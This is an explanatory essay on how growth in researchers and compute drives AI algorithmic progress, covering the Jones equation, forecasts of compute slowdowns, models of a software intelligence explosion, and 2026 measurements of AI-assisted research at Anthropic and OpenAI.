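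Most botanists and historians would not make useful AI researchers, so a pool of one million may be more realistic.

| Yearly growth of research staff | Years until 1 million | Years until 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| 2-fold | 6.6 | 10 |
| 1.6-fold | 9.8 | 14.7 |
| 1.3-fold | 17.6 | 26.3 |

Whitfill and colleagues use the 1.6-fold rate for OpenAI's staff, citing Epoch AI. That is slower than the two- to threefold growth in other estimates for the leading laboratories.

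Growth in research effort would probably slow before growth in headcount did. Ekerdt and Wu's work on American research suggests that newcomers to an expanding profession are less able on average than the people already in it. Laboratories would also have to outbid other employers for the same engineers, so each extra dollar would buy less research.

Karnofsky describes the same limit for the world as a whole. More people could become innovators if poor countries had better nutrition and schools, or if male-dominated fields became more open to women. But the share of people who have a decent chance of it has a ceiling. Once the world reaches that ceiling, research effort can grow only as fast as the population, unless something like advanced AI does the research. If r is 1 and the population grows by 1 per cent a year, technology also grows by 1 per cent a year in the long run. A single field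 can delay this slowdown by recruiting from other fields.

### A freeze in research effort

Suppose research effort stops growing overnight, so that laboratories keep all their researchers and chips but never add more. The Jones equation then gives g, the growth rate of efficiency t years after the freeze. The growth rate at the moment of the freeze is g0.

1. With effort fixed, only the term A^(−beta) changes the growth rate. The logarithm of g therefore falls at the rate beta × g.
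2. This means that g itself changes by −beta × g² per year.
3. Equivalently, 1/g rises by beta each year, so 1/g = 1/g0 + beta × t.
4. Turning both sides over gives g = g0 / (1 + beta × g0 × t).

Adding up this growth over time shows that efficiency rises by a factor of (1 + beta × g0 × t)^(1/beta).

If efficiency was tripling every year before the freeze, g0 is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.10. In the three years after the freeze, efficiency rises about 8.2-fold if beta is 0.4 and about 4.3-fold if beta is 1, compared with 27-fold if the tripling had continued. Laboratories would need a little over six years to get a 27-fold gain if beta is 0.4 and almost 24 years if it is 1.

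The size of the slowdown depends on beta alone. Lambda does not appear in the formula because it describes the response to changes in effort, and effort no longer changes. Knowing that r is 1 is not enough to determine beta, since it only means that beta and lambda are equal, and the steady trends of the past few years fit a high beta as well as a low one.

A gentler slowdown is more likely than a freeze. If effort keeps growing, but at a constant lower rate n, the same equation gives

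A^beta = 1 + (beta × g0) / (lambda × n) × (E^lambda − 1)

where A and E are the factors by which efficiency and effort have risen since the slowdown began. The table compares a freeze with effort that grows 1.3-fold a year, starting in both cases from a yearly tripling of efficiency with r at 1.

| beta and lambda | Gain in 3 years, freeze | Gain in 3 years, effort up 1.3-fold a year | Gain in 10 years, freeze | Gain in 10 years, effort up 1.3-fold a year |
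|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3-fold | 6.0-fold | 12-fold | 55-fold |
| 0.4 | 8.2-fold | 10-fold | 68-fold | 230-fold |
| 0.2 | 13-fold | 15-fold | 330-fold | 890-fold |
| Old trend | 27-fold | 27-fold | 59,000-fold | 59,000-fold |

Over three years, beta matters more than whether the laboratories grow by 30 per cent a year. A field with constant effort and a beta of 0.4 gains more than a field growing at that rate with a beta of 1. Over longer periods the growth of effort matters more, because with 30 per cent growth, efficiency eventually grows by a factor of 1.3 to the power r each year. That is 1.3-fold at r = 1, and between 1.1-fold and 1.7-fold across the estimates for language models, which put r between 0.37 and 2.1.

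Stockfish's beta of 0.48 would imply about a 7-fold gain in the three years after researcher numbers stop growing. Nobody knows whether language models resemble a chess engine in this respect, but a three-year gain between 4-fold and 13-fold seems a fair guess. Even a 13-fold gain is less than half of what the old trend would have produced.

### If hiring slows but compute does not

Staff are only one part of research effort, and laboratories might keep buying chips long after they ran out of people to hire. Suppose staff and experiment compute had both been tripling each year, and then staff numbers stopped growing while compute kept tripling. If staff account for a third of effort, effort would still grow 2.1-fold a year, and if r is 1, efficiency would eventually grow at the same rate. If staff account for two-thirds, both rates would be 1.4-fold.

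Both weights have some support. Salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing several leading models, but Whitfill and colleagues use a weight of 0.67 for staff at OpenAI, an estimate Whitfill and Anson Ho made earlier in 2025. The calculation also assumes that extra compute can make up for missing researchers at a steady rate. If each experiment needs a person to design it and interpret the result, the laboratories would slow down more than calculated.

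A hiring freeze would affect the abilities of finished models less than efficiency, since models also improve when developers train them with more compute. A rough calculation can be made from Whitfill and colleagues' figures for OpenAI: staff growing 1.6-fold a year, a weight of 0.67 on staff, r at 0.95, and a doubling every seven months in the length of tasks models can complete. Staff growth then contributed only about a tenth of the growth in task length, and compute contributed nearly all the rest. If this is right, a shortage of researchers would be much less serious than a shortage of chips. However, the result relies on the weights being about right for a situation no laboratory has been in.

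### Forecasts of a slowdown in compute

Compute also has limits. *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) says that exponential growth in inputs gets harder and harder and "quickly becomes impossible", although investment in AI showed no sign of slowing at the time.

*Slowdown After 2028*, an online essay, estimates that the compute of the largest training systems has been growing about 3.55-fold a year, mostly because developers spend more on each new system. At that pace, the largest system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. The essay describes the 2030 figure as unlikely unless AI has become much more capable by then. If spending levelled off, compute would grow only as fast as chips become cheaper, about 1.4-fold a year. Another 2,000-fold increase, like the one expected between 2022 and 2028, would then take 22 years.

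Flat spending would also slow the growth of research effort. If a laboratory has a fixed budget, spends a third of it on a constant number of staff, and gets 1.4 times as much experiment compute each year, its effort grows about 1.25-fold a year, close to the 1.3-fold case in the table above.

Cheaper chips and faster economic growth would postpone the limit on spending, but not by much. If the cost of a system kept rising as fast as it does between 2028 and 2030 in the essay's figures, it would reach about $10 trillion in 2033, roughly a third of current annual US GDP. Basil Halperin, one of Cunningham's co-authors, has a forthcoming essay on this problem, *Running out of GDP*. As Cunningham and colleagues summarize it, productivity may not grow fast enough to support continued investment in AI research. A laboratory can keep raising its spending faster than the economy grows only while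 AI takes a larger share of the economy.

Cunningham and colleagues also report that AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, and faster at some companies, but that outside investors still pay for most of the laboratories' spending. Spending could therefore slow abruptly if investors lost confidence, even if revenue kept rising.

Other forecasters expect construction times to slow the growth of compute before a lack of funding does. Epoch AI argues in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* that investors unsure of their returns will spend in smaller steps and wait to see how each product sells. Larger projects also take longer to get from first plans to a finished product. In Epoch AI's *AI in 2040*, a speaker estimates that training compute has been growing about fivefold a year and thinks the rate has probably already dropped because data centres now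 take so long to build. Local opposition adds to the delay. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count showing that developers cancelled at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026 after residents objected.

### What slower compute would do to progress

Whitfill and colleagues tried to estimate how far such a slowdown would delay more capable AI. They measured an AI model's ability by the length of software task it has a 50% chance of completing, which METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, calls the model's time horizon. In their model, compute affects the time horizon because developers use it both to train AI models and to test new methods.

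For example, suppose r is 1 and compute quadruples every year. Efficiency then quadruples as well, so the combined effect is the same as 16 times the compute. If compute only doubles each year, so does efficiency, and the combined effect is fourfold, which is half as much progress on a logarithmic scale. Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of the time horizon. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed staff to keep growing at their usual rate, growth in the time horizon slowed by about 45 per cent instead of 50.

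They then applied the model to OpenAI's own spending forecasts, as reported by the news site The Information in September 2025. In these forecasts, OpenAI's compute grows at about its old rate until 2028 and more slowly after that. An AI system that completes month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. One that completes them 80 per cent of the time would be delayed by seven years. The delay is longer for harder goals because more of the progress towards them has to happen after compute growth slows.

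The delays matter more than the dates, which Whitfill and colleagues based on the trend from 2019 to 2025. Newer models have improved faster than that. The delays depend on the assumption that extra compute lengthens the tasks a model can complete by the same proportion, however large the model is. In the two model families they tested, the gain was somewhat smaller for the largest models. When they allowed for this, the delay for week-long tasks grew from two years to seven.

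METR's researchers expected a milder effect when they introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They thought limited compute would slow the trend "somewhat" and that laboratories would partly compensate by investing more in better methods. Whitfill and colleagues' main model rules out this compensation because it assumes that better methods come only from experiments, which need the same scarce compute. If skilled researchers can find good methods with few experiments, METR's view is better. METR's researchers also expected AI to take over much of AI research before models could complete month-long tasks, which would shorten the wait for such models. Whitfill and colleagues leave this out and say that their model holds only until it happens.

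Such forecasts are very sensitive to the growth rate. METR's researchers started from a model with a time horizon of 39 minutes, assumed a doubling every 218 days, and calculated that models would reach month-long tasks in about 4.8 years. If each doubling took twice as long, they would need 9.6 years.

### The case for trusting the straight line

Many people have wrongly predicted the end of an exponential trend. Scott Alexander drew on this record in *Is Science Slowing Down?* (2018), which he wrote after attending a conference about Bloom and colleagues' findings. Most attendees thought better institutions could fix the fall in research productivity. Alexander thought there was nothing to fix, and that we should normally expect exponentially rising effort to produce constant progress.

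He argued that it would be absurd to expect progress to rise in proportion to the number of researchers. The American economy grew by about 2 per cent a year in 1930, and the number of American researchers has since grown about 25-fold. If economic growth had risen in proportion, it would now be about 50 per cent a year, and someone who earned $30,000 in 2000 would have earned around $50 million in 2018. He also argued that if ten founders of psychology produced ten great insights in a generation, nobody would expect today's hundred thousand experimental psychologists to produce a hundred thousand.

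The pattern seems widespread. According to *How AI could slow scientific progress*, the yearly number of scientific papers rose 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while every available measure of progress stayed constant or slowed.

Alexander considered three explanations. Perhaps only a few brilliant people make discoveries, and they would have joined the field however small it was. Perhaps universities have become worse places to do research. Or perhaps the easy discoveries have already been made. He thought only this last explanation could cover everything from ancient Greece to modern marathon records.

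How much a hiring freeze would harm a laboratory depends on which of these explanations is right. If only a few brilliant people matter and the laboratory already employs them, extra staff add almost nothing, so lambda is close to zero and a freeze would do little harm. If the easy discoveries have gone, beta is high and progress depends on adding more people. Alexander prefers this second explanation, under which a freeze would do the most harm.

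Someone at the conference raised the problem that if science needs ever more researchers, it must stagnate once everyone who could be a researcher already is one. Alexander replied that common sense has been a poor guide to when steady trends, which he called the "Gods Of Straight Lines", will end. A forecaster in 1970 would have laughed at the idea of ten billion transistors on a chip and been wrong. He accepted that trends sometimes break and that Moore's law seemed to be slowing. He also pointed to a survey in which AI researchers expected AI systems to start doing science in about thirty years, which would remove the shortage of researchers.

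The record of past trends is good evidence against the claim that a number is too large to be possible. It is much weaker evidence that a trend will continue if the effort behind it grows more slowly, because effort kept rising in most of the famous cases. Chip makers, for example, passed one supposed limit after another while raising their research effort 18-fold.

Effort in those cases also rose slowly enough to continue for generations. It grew by about 7 per cent a year in chips and a little over 4 per cent a year in the American economy since the 1930s, and the 500-fold rise in scientific papers averages about 5.4 per cent a year. At 5.4 per cent a year, a field of 10,000 people would take 128 years to reach ten million, compared with a little over six if it tripled each year. The straight lines in AI depend on a rate of growth in effort that no field could maintain for even two decades,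 so we can infer little about how long they will last from how long the older trends did.

A better argument for the straight line is that when each generation of AI models earns more money, laboratories can afford more staff and chips, much as demand for computing paid for the growth of chip research. Some forecasters also argue that moderate changes in investment barely change a trend, because better tools speed up research while easy ideas run out, and the two effects roughly cancel. Both arguments could hold for several years, but neither solves the problem that the number of researchers is limited, unless the better tools begin to do the researchers' work.

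### Has progress changed speed when effort did?

If progress depended only on calendar time, a change in research effort would have no effect on it, whereas the Jones equation predicts a delayed effect. Both explanations fit a steady trend in progress with steadily rising effort, so only cases in which the growth of effort changed can distinguish them.

The long records contain few clear cases. Chip research and American research both grew too smoothly to be much use. The estimated beta is below zero for cotton and very high for corn when the count of crop research includes crop protection. Growth in yields also depends on weather and fertiliser, so neither result is strong evidence.

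Stockfish provides the clearest evidence that effort matters, since Erdil and colleagues predicted its progress slightly better when they took effort into account. But at their estimate of lambda, halving the number of tests would at first have cut the growth rate by only about a quarter.

Language models may have provided a partial test of what happens when one input to AI progress stops growing fast. They kept improving in the year to early 2026, although the compute used in the largest training runs hardly grew. This counts against forecasts based on training compute alone. It does not show that progress can continue without more effort, because laboratories were still hiring, running more experiments and spending heavily on data.

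Even if researcher numbers stopped growing entirely, the slowdown in algorithmic progress would be hard to detect at first. Over the next three years, efficiency would still grow by an average of 2.3-fold a year if beta were 0.2, and 2-fold a year if it were 0.4. Epoch AI's 80 per cent range for the present rate runs from 2-fold to 50-fold, so outside researchers using today's methods could not reliably distinguish either result from no slowdown. The average would fall outside that range within three years only if beta were near 1, when it would be 1.6-fold a year.

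## Models in which AI replaces the researchers

A laboratory that has run out of people to hire could still raise its research effort if AI systems did the research. When better methods halve the computing that each copy of a system needs for a day's work, the laboratory can run twice as many copies on the same chips. Those copies then look for further improvements, which allow the laboratory to run still more copies. Forecasters have used the Jones equation to work out whether this loop would speed up or slow down.

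These models mostly cover an extreme case, in which AI can do everything a human researcher does and the laboratory never adds more chips. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) call progress that keeps accelerating under these conditions a "software intelligence explosion".

### Why r = 1 is the threshold

The number of AI researchers equals the available compute divided by the compute that each one uses. If A measures how efficiently a laboratory can run its systems, research effort is proportional to compute × A. Efficiency in running a system and efficiency in training it are different things, but Eth and Davidson expect them to improve at roughly similar rates. The Jones equation then becomes

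growth rate of A = theta × A^(−beta) × (compute × A)^lambda

Compute stays constant, so it can join theta in a single constant:

growth rate of A = constant × A^(lambda − beta)

Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(lambda − beta). If lambda is larger than beta, r is above 1 and each doubling takes less time than the last, while if r is below 1, each takes longer. If r is exactly 1, efficiency keeps growing at a constant percentage rate with no new people or chips.

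Eth and Davidson illustrate this with an AI researcher that writes one paper a month. The first doubling of efficiency takes two papers, and so two months. Each doubling also doubles the number of copies that can run. If each doubling needs three times as many papers as the one before, two copies take three months to write the next six papers, and four copies take four and a half months to write the 18 after that. Progress slows down, and r is about 0.63. If each doubling needs only one and a half times as many papers, the first three doublings take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months. Progress speeds up, and r is about 1.7. In theory, efficiency becomes infinite after eight months.

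In reality a task must take some minimum amount of computing, so r has to fall towards zero as methods approach that limit. Progress continues even when r is below 1. If r is 0.7 and efficiency takes a month to double the first time, it rises about 30-fold in the first year.

### Adjusting the historical record

All the historical estimates of r come from periods when humans did the research and the number of chips was growing quickly. Eth and Davidson start from the estimates by Erdil and colleagues for image recognition, chess and other software, and add a rough one for algorithms in general. The median algorithm for large problems has improved by 28 per cent a year, while American programming jobs and computer science degrees have grown by about 7 per cent a year, which gives an r of about 4. Their best guess for AI software is between 1 and 4, which they lower to between 0.5 and 2 if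 the amount of hardware is constant.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) gives the reasoning in more detail. Davidson and Thomas Houlden start with the estimate for image recognition and make five adjustments to it.

| Adjustment | Change | Estimate of r afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point: image recognition, 2012–2022 | – | 1.4 |
| Better methods make AI smarter as well as more numerous | × 2 | 2.8 |
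| Post-training has improved too | × 1.45 | 4 |
| Experiment compute stops growing | × 0.75 | 3 |
| Training runs stop getting larger | × 9/16 | 1.7 |
| Researchers use up more of the easy ideas by 2030 | − 0.5 | 1.2 |

The first adjustment matters most. A laboratory that finds a training method twice as efficient can build the same system with half the compute, or a better system with the same compute. Davidson and Houlden ask how many doublings in the number of AI researchers the better system would be worth. Small machine-learning experiments suggest 1.7 and studies of human productivity suggest 2.5, so they use 2. The final estimate would be about 1.0 if they used 1.7, and 0.6 if they left out the adjustment.

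The factor of 9/16 adjusts for methods that help only in larger training runs. It replaces the nine-month doubling time for image recognition with Hernandez and Brown's 16-month doubling time at a fixed level of performance. The two figures also differ for other reasons, so the correction is approximate.

Davidson and Houlden let r range from a third of the median to three times the median, or 0.4 to 3.6, with probability spread evenly on a log scale. About 58 per cent of that distribution lies above 1, which is why they put the chance that progress accelerates at first at roughly 60 per cent. That figure depends entirely on the median and width they chose, and a median of 1.0 would have given 50 per cent.

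They also estimate r from running costs alone, ignoring any gain in intelligence, and get between 1 and 2. This estimate leaves out the last three adjustments in the table, which would reduce it to between 0.3 and 0.6. The case for self-sustaining acceleration therefore relies heavily on AI researchers becoming smarter.

### The initial jump and the acceleration after it

Davidson and Houlden distinguish the acceleration from the initial jump in speed when AI takes over the research. They suppose that 30 AI systems replace each researcher, each as able as the person and thinking 30 times as fast, so research labour rises 900-fold. They estimate that software would then improve between 2 and 32 times as fast as before, with a median of 8. Five AI researchers surveyed gave estimates equivalent to a 10-fold speed-up on average when asked directly, and 28-fold when asked to add up separate gains.

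Most of the speed-up in the results comes from the initial jump in the pace of software progress. At eight times the old pace, one year yields eight years of software progress. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software, so this equals four years of overall progress, even without further acceleration. Their simulations give about a 60 per cent chance of more than three years of progress within one year, and about a 20 per cent chance of more than ten.

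The pace of progress changes slowly when r is near the threshold of 1. In the model, doubling the number of AI researchers makes progress only about 1.23 times as fast, because copies duplicate each other's work and compete for chips. If r stayed at 1.2, each doubling of efficiency would take about 3 per cent less time than the last, and the pace would double only after efficiency had risen a million-fold. If r were 0.8, each doubling would take about 5 per cent longer than the last. Whether r is slightly above or below 1 would therefore hardly matter in the first few months.

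Training time is a further obstacle, since the largest runs take months. Eth and Davidson reply that a laboratory could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten its training runs. When Forethought's researchers included this in their simulations, the results barely changed.

### Many weak researchers or a few strong ones

Converting intelligence into a number of copies is questionable. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that under the Jones equation, a large enough group of first-year computing students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

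Tadepalli instead treats research as a collection of tasks that all have to get done. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work a chip does on those tasks. Both must improve fast enough for progress to accelerate by itself. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its tasks almost instantly, but the research still has to wait for people to finish theirs. If only capability improves, the same limited amount of AI labour is spread over more and more tasks.

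Each condition has its own returns, and both must exceed 1. For efficiency, Tadepalli divides growth in efficiency by growth in laboratory staff, which gives returns of 1.07, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.45 to 2.52. For capability, he uses METR's measurements of the length of task that AI models can complete. He estimates that each doubling of that length lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the work that only people could do before. This gives returns of 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

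The capability figure relies on the lengths of only 96 test tasks, which Tadepalli takes to represent AI research. The 60 per cent could be anywhere from 30 to 73 per cent within the range he considers for how work is spread over short and long tasks. Laboratories also do work that is harder to time and score than test tasks.

Both conditions hold in 49 per cent of his simulations, a share he declines to call a probability. The speed of efficiency progress accounts for 45 per cent of the uncertainty, more than any other factor. No simulations accelerate in the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress, compared with 85 per cent in the fifth with the fastest. The largest obstacle to an answer is therefore the wide disagreement over how quickly language models are becoming more efficient.

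### Experiments need compute

This leaves open whether AI systems doing research could achieve much with a constant number of chips. An AI system can think of a thousand new training methods in a day, but experiments are still needed to find out which ones work. Cunningham and colleagues list experiment compute as a possible bottleneck, along with human labour, the compute that runs AI systems and the compute that trains them.

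Suppose experiment compute has weight p in research effort and AI labour has weight 1 − p:

effort = (experiment compute)^p × (compute × A)^(1 − p)

With compute constant, effort now grows in proportion to A^(1 − p) instead of A. Putting this into the Jones equation gives

growth rate of A = constant × A^((1 − p) × lambda − beta)

Progress accelerates only if (1 − p) × lambda is larger than beta, or equivalently if (1 − p) × r is above 1.

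| Weight of experiment compute, p | r must be above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 1.3 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.67 | 3 |

With r at 1.2 and p at 0.4, for example, the product r(1 − p) is 0.72 and progress slows down. At the central estimate for language models, an r of about 1, the product is below 1 for any p above zero. At the highest estimate, 2.1, it is above 1 only if p is below about 0.5. Tadepalli leaves experiment compute out of his model, and his efficiency returns of 1.07 would fall below 1 if compute had a weight of more than about 7 per cent.

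Multiplying Forethought's estimate of 1.2 by 0.6 would count the compute limit twice, because Davidson and Houlden had already allowed for compute. They give AI labour a weight (1 − p) of 0.5, and their 1.2 is that weight multiplied by an r of 2.4.

Their adjustment for this may still be too small. If researchers and experiment compute had grown equally fast in the past, a weight of a half would mean halving the historical estimate once compute stopped growing. They cut it only by a quarter, from 4 to 3. Halving it would lower the final figure from 1.2 to about 0.8. They defend the smaller cut by arguing that the most important experiments are nearly as large as the biggest training runs. Those runs have grown with the supply of chips, so laboratories can't do many more such experiments than before, and the historical record already reflects what researchers achieve with a roughly constant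 number of them.

There is little evidence on p. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated it at about two-thirds, based mainly on OpenAI's 2024 budget, which included $1 billion for research compute and $700 million for salaries. Whitfill and colleagues later gave the two-thirds weight to staff instead of compute, which would make the condition much easier to meet.

Researchers' impressions suggest a lower p than the budget does. Forecasters working on *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, asked AI researchers how much more slowly they would progress with a tenth of their compute. The researchers estimated 40 per cent, which implies a lambda × p of about 0.22 in the Jones equation. With lambda at 0.6, the value Davidson and Houlden use, p is about 0.37, and r would have to be above 1.6.

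### Can more thinking replace experiments?

How well extra researchers can make up for missing compute depends on the elasticity of substitution. This is the percentage change in the ratio of compute to staff when their relative price changes by one per cent. If it is 1, the formula with p is correct. If it is above 1, the two inputs are substitutes, and a laboratory can make progress with either one alone. If it is below 1, they are complements, and a fixed amount of compute caps research effort however many AI researchers the laboratory runs.

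The table shows how far unlimited AI labour could raise research effort if compute stays constant and the two inputs start with equal weight. This ceiling depends strongly on the elasticity.

| Elasticity of substitution | Largest possible rise in effort |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.3-fold |
| 0.5 | 2-fold |
| 0.75 | 8-fold |
| 0.9 | 512-fold |
| 1 or more | no limit |

AI researchers would reach the ceiling almost at once if the elasticity were 0.5, but at 0.9 the ceiling might not matter for years.

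Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over this period, and they measured how far the laboratories shifted towards it. For each one per cent fall in the relative price of compute, research compute per employee rose by about 2.6 per cent, which makes compute and researchers strong substitutes.

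They then changed one assumption. Useful experiments may have to grow with models, so the relevant input could be the number of near-full-size experiments a laboratory can run. The price of computation fell, but the price of one full-size experiment rose faster than wages, and laboratories still spent a growing share of their money on compute. Under this assumption, the elasticity of substitution is −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and labor and experiments are nearly perfect complements.

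If the first result is right, progress accelerates whenever r is above 1, as in the simple model. If the second is right, progress accelerates only if beta is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible because a constant number of human researchers could then produce an explosion.

Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed that every laboratory in every year used a third as much for research as for training. In the second version, this assumption makes the number of full-size experiments constant, so the data contain no variation in the input they were studying. They acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong. The assumed ratio is also hard to reconcile with Josh You's estimate that only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs.

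The first result is fragile too. It fell from 2.58 to 0.89 (standard error 0.10) when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently. They describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar to the main result, but 0.89 is on the other side of the dividing line.

### Do better algorithms make experiments cheaper?

Eth and Davidson's main reply to the compute objection is that better methods save compute in experiments as well. If researchers learned to train a system the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, on a laptop, anyone with a laptop could run experiments of that size. Experiment compute should then also be multiplied by A:

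effort = (compute × A)^p × (compute × A)^(1 − p) = compute × A

The weight p drops out and the threshold returns to r = 1.

Better algorithms let a laboratory run more experiments on systems of a given capability with the same chips, but Whitfill and Wu explain why this doesn't hold for full-size experiments, which must keep up with the best system. Suppose a laboratory's largest training run uses 10,000 chips for three months. A better method lets it train a more capable system with those chips, but testing an idea at the new frontier still takes 10,000 chips for three months.

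Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how large an experiment has to be. Eth and Davidson note that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. This is good evidence that researchers can forecast how a known method will perform when they scale it up, but weaker evidence that they can tell from small tests which new methods will work at scale. The experience of laboratories and the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that they often can't. The ability to extrapolate must also keep improving. If small experiments are always a thousandth of full size, a laboratory can run a thousand times as many, but that factor stays constant, so the condition for acceleration is the same as before.

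Eth and Davidson add that AI researchers could get more out of each experiment by removing bugs before a run starts, choosing the most promising ideas, stopping a run once the result is clear and studying every result in depth. These gains could be large, but if half of all experiments are wasted, eliminating the waste can double output only once. Such gains would make the initial jump bigger but add little to the acceleration.

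Moving to research that needs less compute is a better way around the limit. Prompting, fine-tuning (short additional training of a finished model) and software that lets a model use tools all need relatively small experiments. Eth and Davidson suggest that laboratories would shift towards such work if chips became the constraint. Their range of 0.5 to 2 reflects uncertainty about whether progress needs large experiments, with the lower end applying if it does. It is unknown how far these improvements could go without larger training runs.

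### Experiments on research itself

Ho and Whitfill, who had estimated r for several AI fields, concluded for three main reasons that better statistics on past progress would add little.

Counts of researchers miss ideas that cross from one field to another. The Transformer, for example, uses shortcuts between network layers, which researchers had developed for image recognition. Estimates of progress usually give one average growth rate, which can't show whether progress sped up. The Jones equation was designed for economies in which research grows by a few per cent a year, whereas automation might increase it a thousandfold in a short time. The equation sets no limit on how much research can happen in parallel, so with enough AI researchers it gives years of progress in minutes, even though some experiments can't begin until others have finished.

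They proposed three kinds of experiment. Researchers could vary training data and algorithms separately to measure how much progress comes from each. They could test whether methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones. And a laboratory could randomly assign researchers different compute budgets and compare how much they discover, a trial similar to the one Cunningham and colleagues suggest.

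The last of these would measure p directly. Suppose teams with twice the compute progressed 25 per cent faster, and teams with twice the staff 20 per cent faster. Lambda × p would then be 0.32 and lambda × (1 − p) would be 0.26, so lambda would be 0.59 and p would be 0.55. If r is 1, beta is also 0.59, more than twice the 0.26 that AI labour contributes, so progress would slow down. The laboratory would still need a separate estimate of beta, and the effect of doubling a team would be weak evidence of what happens when labour grows 900-fold.

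Outsiders can run small versions of these experiments, but testing methods at the largest scale takes as much compute as training a leading model. Only a few companies have that much, so the most informative trials would have to happen inside them. Ho and Whitfill did not expect even those trials to settle the question, because researchers might still interpret the results with the wrong model.

### Feedback through chips and the wider economy

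Compute may not stay constant, because laboratories are still buying chips and AI could help design better ones. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model an economy in which progress in one sector makes research in the others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth accelerates if these two effects together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. In a simulation where AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the research in other sectors, growth becomes infinite within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't change this if AI takes over tasks quickly enough.

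A simplified calculation with two sectors shows why such a small share could matter. AI research effort grows with both software and chips, so its growth rate is the sum of theirs. In steady growth, each technology grows at r times the growth of its research effort. If AI labour has a weight of f in chip research, then

growth of software = r(software) × growth of AI effort

growth of chips = f × r(chips) × growth of AI effort

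Adding the two lines shows that the loop sustains itself when r(software) + f × r(chips) equals 1, and accelerates when the sum is larger. Here r(software) already allows for experiment compute. Chips have an r of about 5, so a weight (f) of 5 per cent adds 0.25, and software would need an r of 0.75 for the loop to sustain itself. The calculation assumes that better chips replace old ones immediately, but companies take years to build factories and data centres, so this loop would be far slower than one that runs through software alone.

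William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse apply the same equation to technology in general. The American figures give a rough idea of the possible scale. With r at 0.27, research effort that tripled every year would eventually raise productivity by about 35 per cent a year. At that rate, a century of progress at the post-war pace would take less than five years. If laboratories, field trials and other physical inputs had half the weight in research and did not grow, the same progress would take almost ten years. Both estimates leave out the years in which AI would contribute only a small part of the world's research, and the time firms need to adopt new inventions.

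## AI-assisted research at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025 and 2026

The forecasts of a software intelligence explosion assume that AI does all of a laboratory's research. In 2026, people at Anthropic and OpenAI still chose what to work on, but AI agents wrote much of the code and ran many of the experiments. These agents are language models that use tools such as a code editor to carry out a task over many steps. Both companies have published measurements of this work, and METR has studied Anthropic's internal data. The numbers allow a rough test of whether AI already contributes enough to research for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips.

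### How much of the work AI does

In September 2026 Anthropic introduced an index of how far Claude, its AI system, has taken over the company's AI research. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports the main result, and IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, internal messages and documents for July 2026 and sorted them into 542 categories of varying detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded the findings on a scale from Epoch AI. The scale runs from no AI involvement to AI working without people. At the second-highest level Claude "leads", which means it does most of the task from a general instruction while a person only supervises.

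Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. It at least collaborated on over 90 per cent, and worked entirely alone on none. Claude assigned these grades itself. They don't measure how much faster the research went, so the index is consistent with different speed-ups. If the percentages were shares of staff time, and the 26 per cent took no human time while nothing else changed, staff would get through their work about 1.35 times as fast. If Claude also halved the time for another 64 per cent, they would be about 2.4 times as fast.

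OpenAI uses different measures. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Until June, agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for fewer hours than people worked. By mid-August they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. The median researcher's agents used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, or about $156,000 over 260 working days.

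People still steered the agents a good deal. Over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind its measures of agent use, because the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time and limited compute will slow others. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI's compute had also grown a great deal since 2025.

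### From faster staff to more research effort

Uplift is how many times more work a researcher gets done with AI help. It multiplies only the staff's part of research effort. If staff output has a weight of one-third and experiment compute has the rest, a fourfold uplift raises effort by a factor of 4^(1/3), or about 1.6. If staff output has a weight of two-thirds, the factor is about 2.5.

Even within the staff's own work, speeding up one step leaves the others as slow as before, which limits the overall speedup (Amdahl's law). The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review became the bottleneck at Anthropic once Claude was producing so much code.

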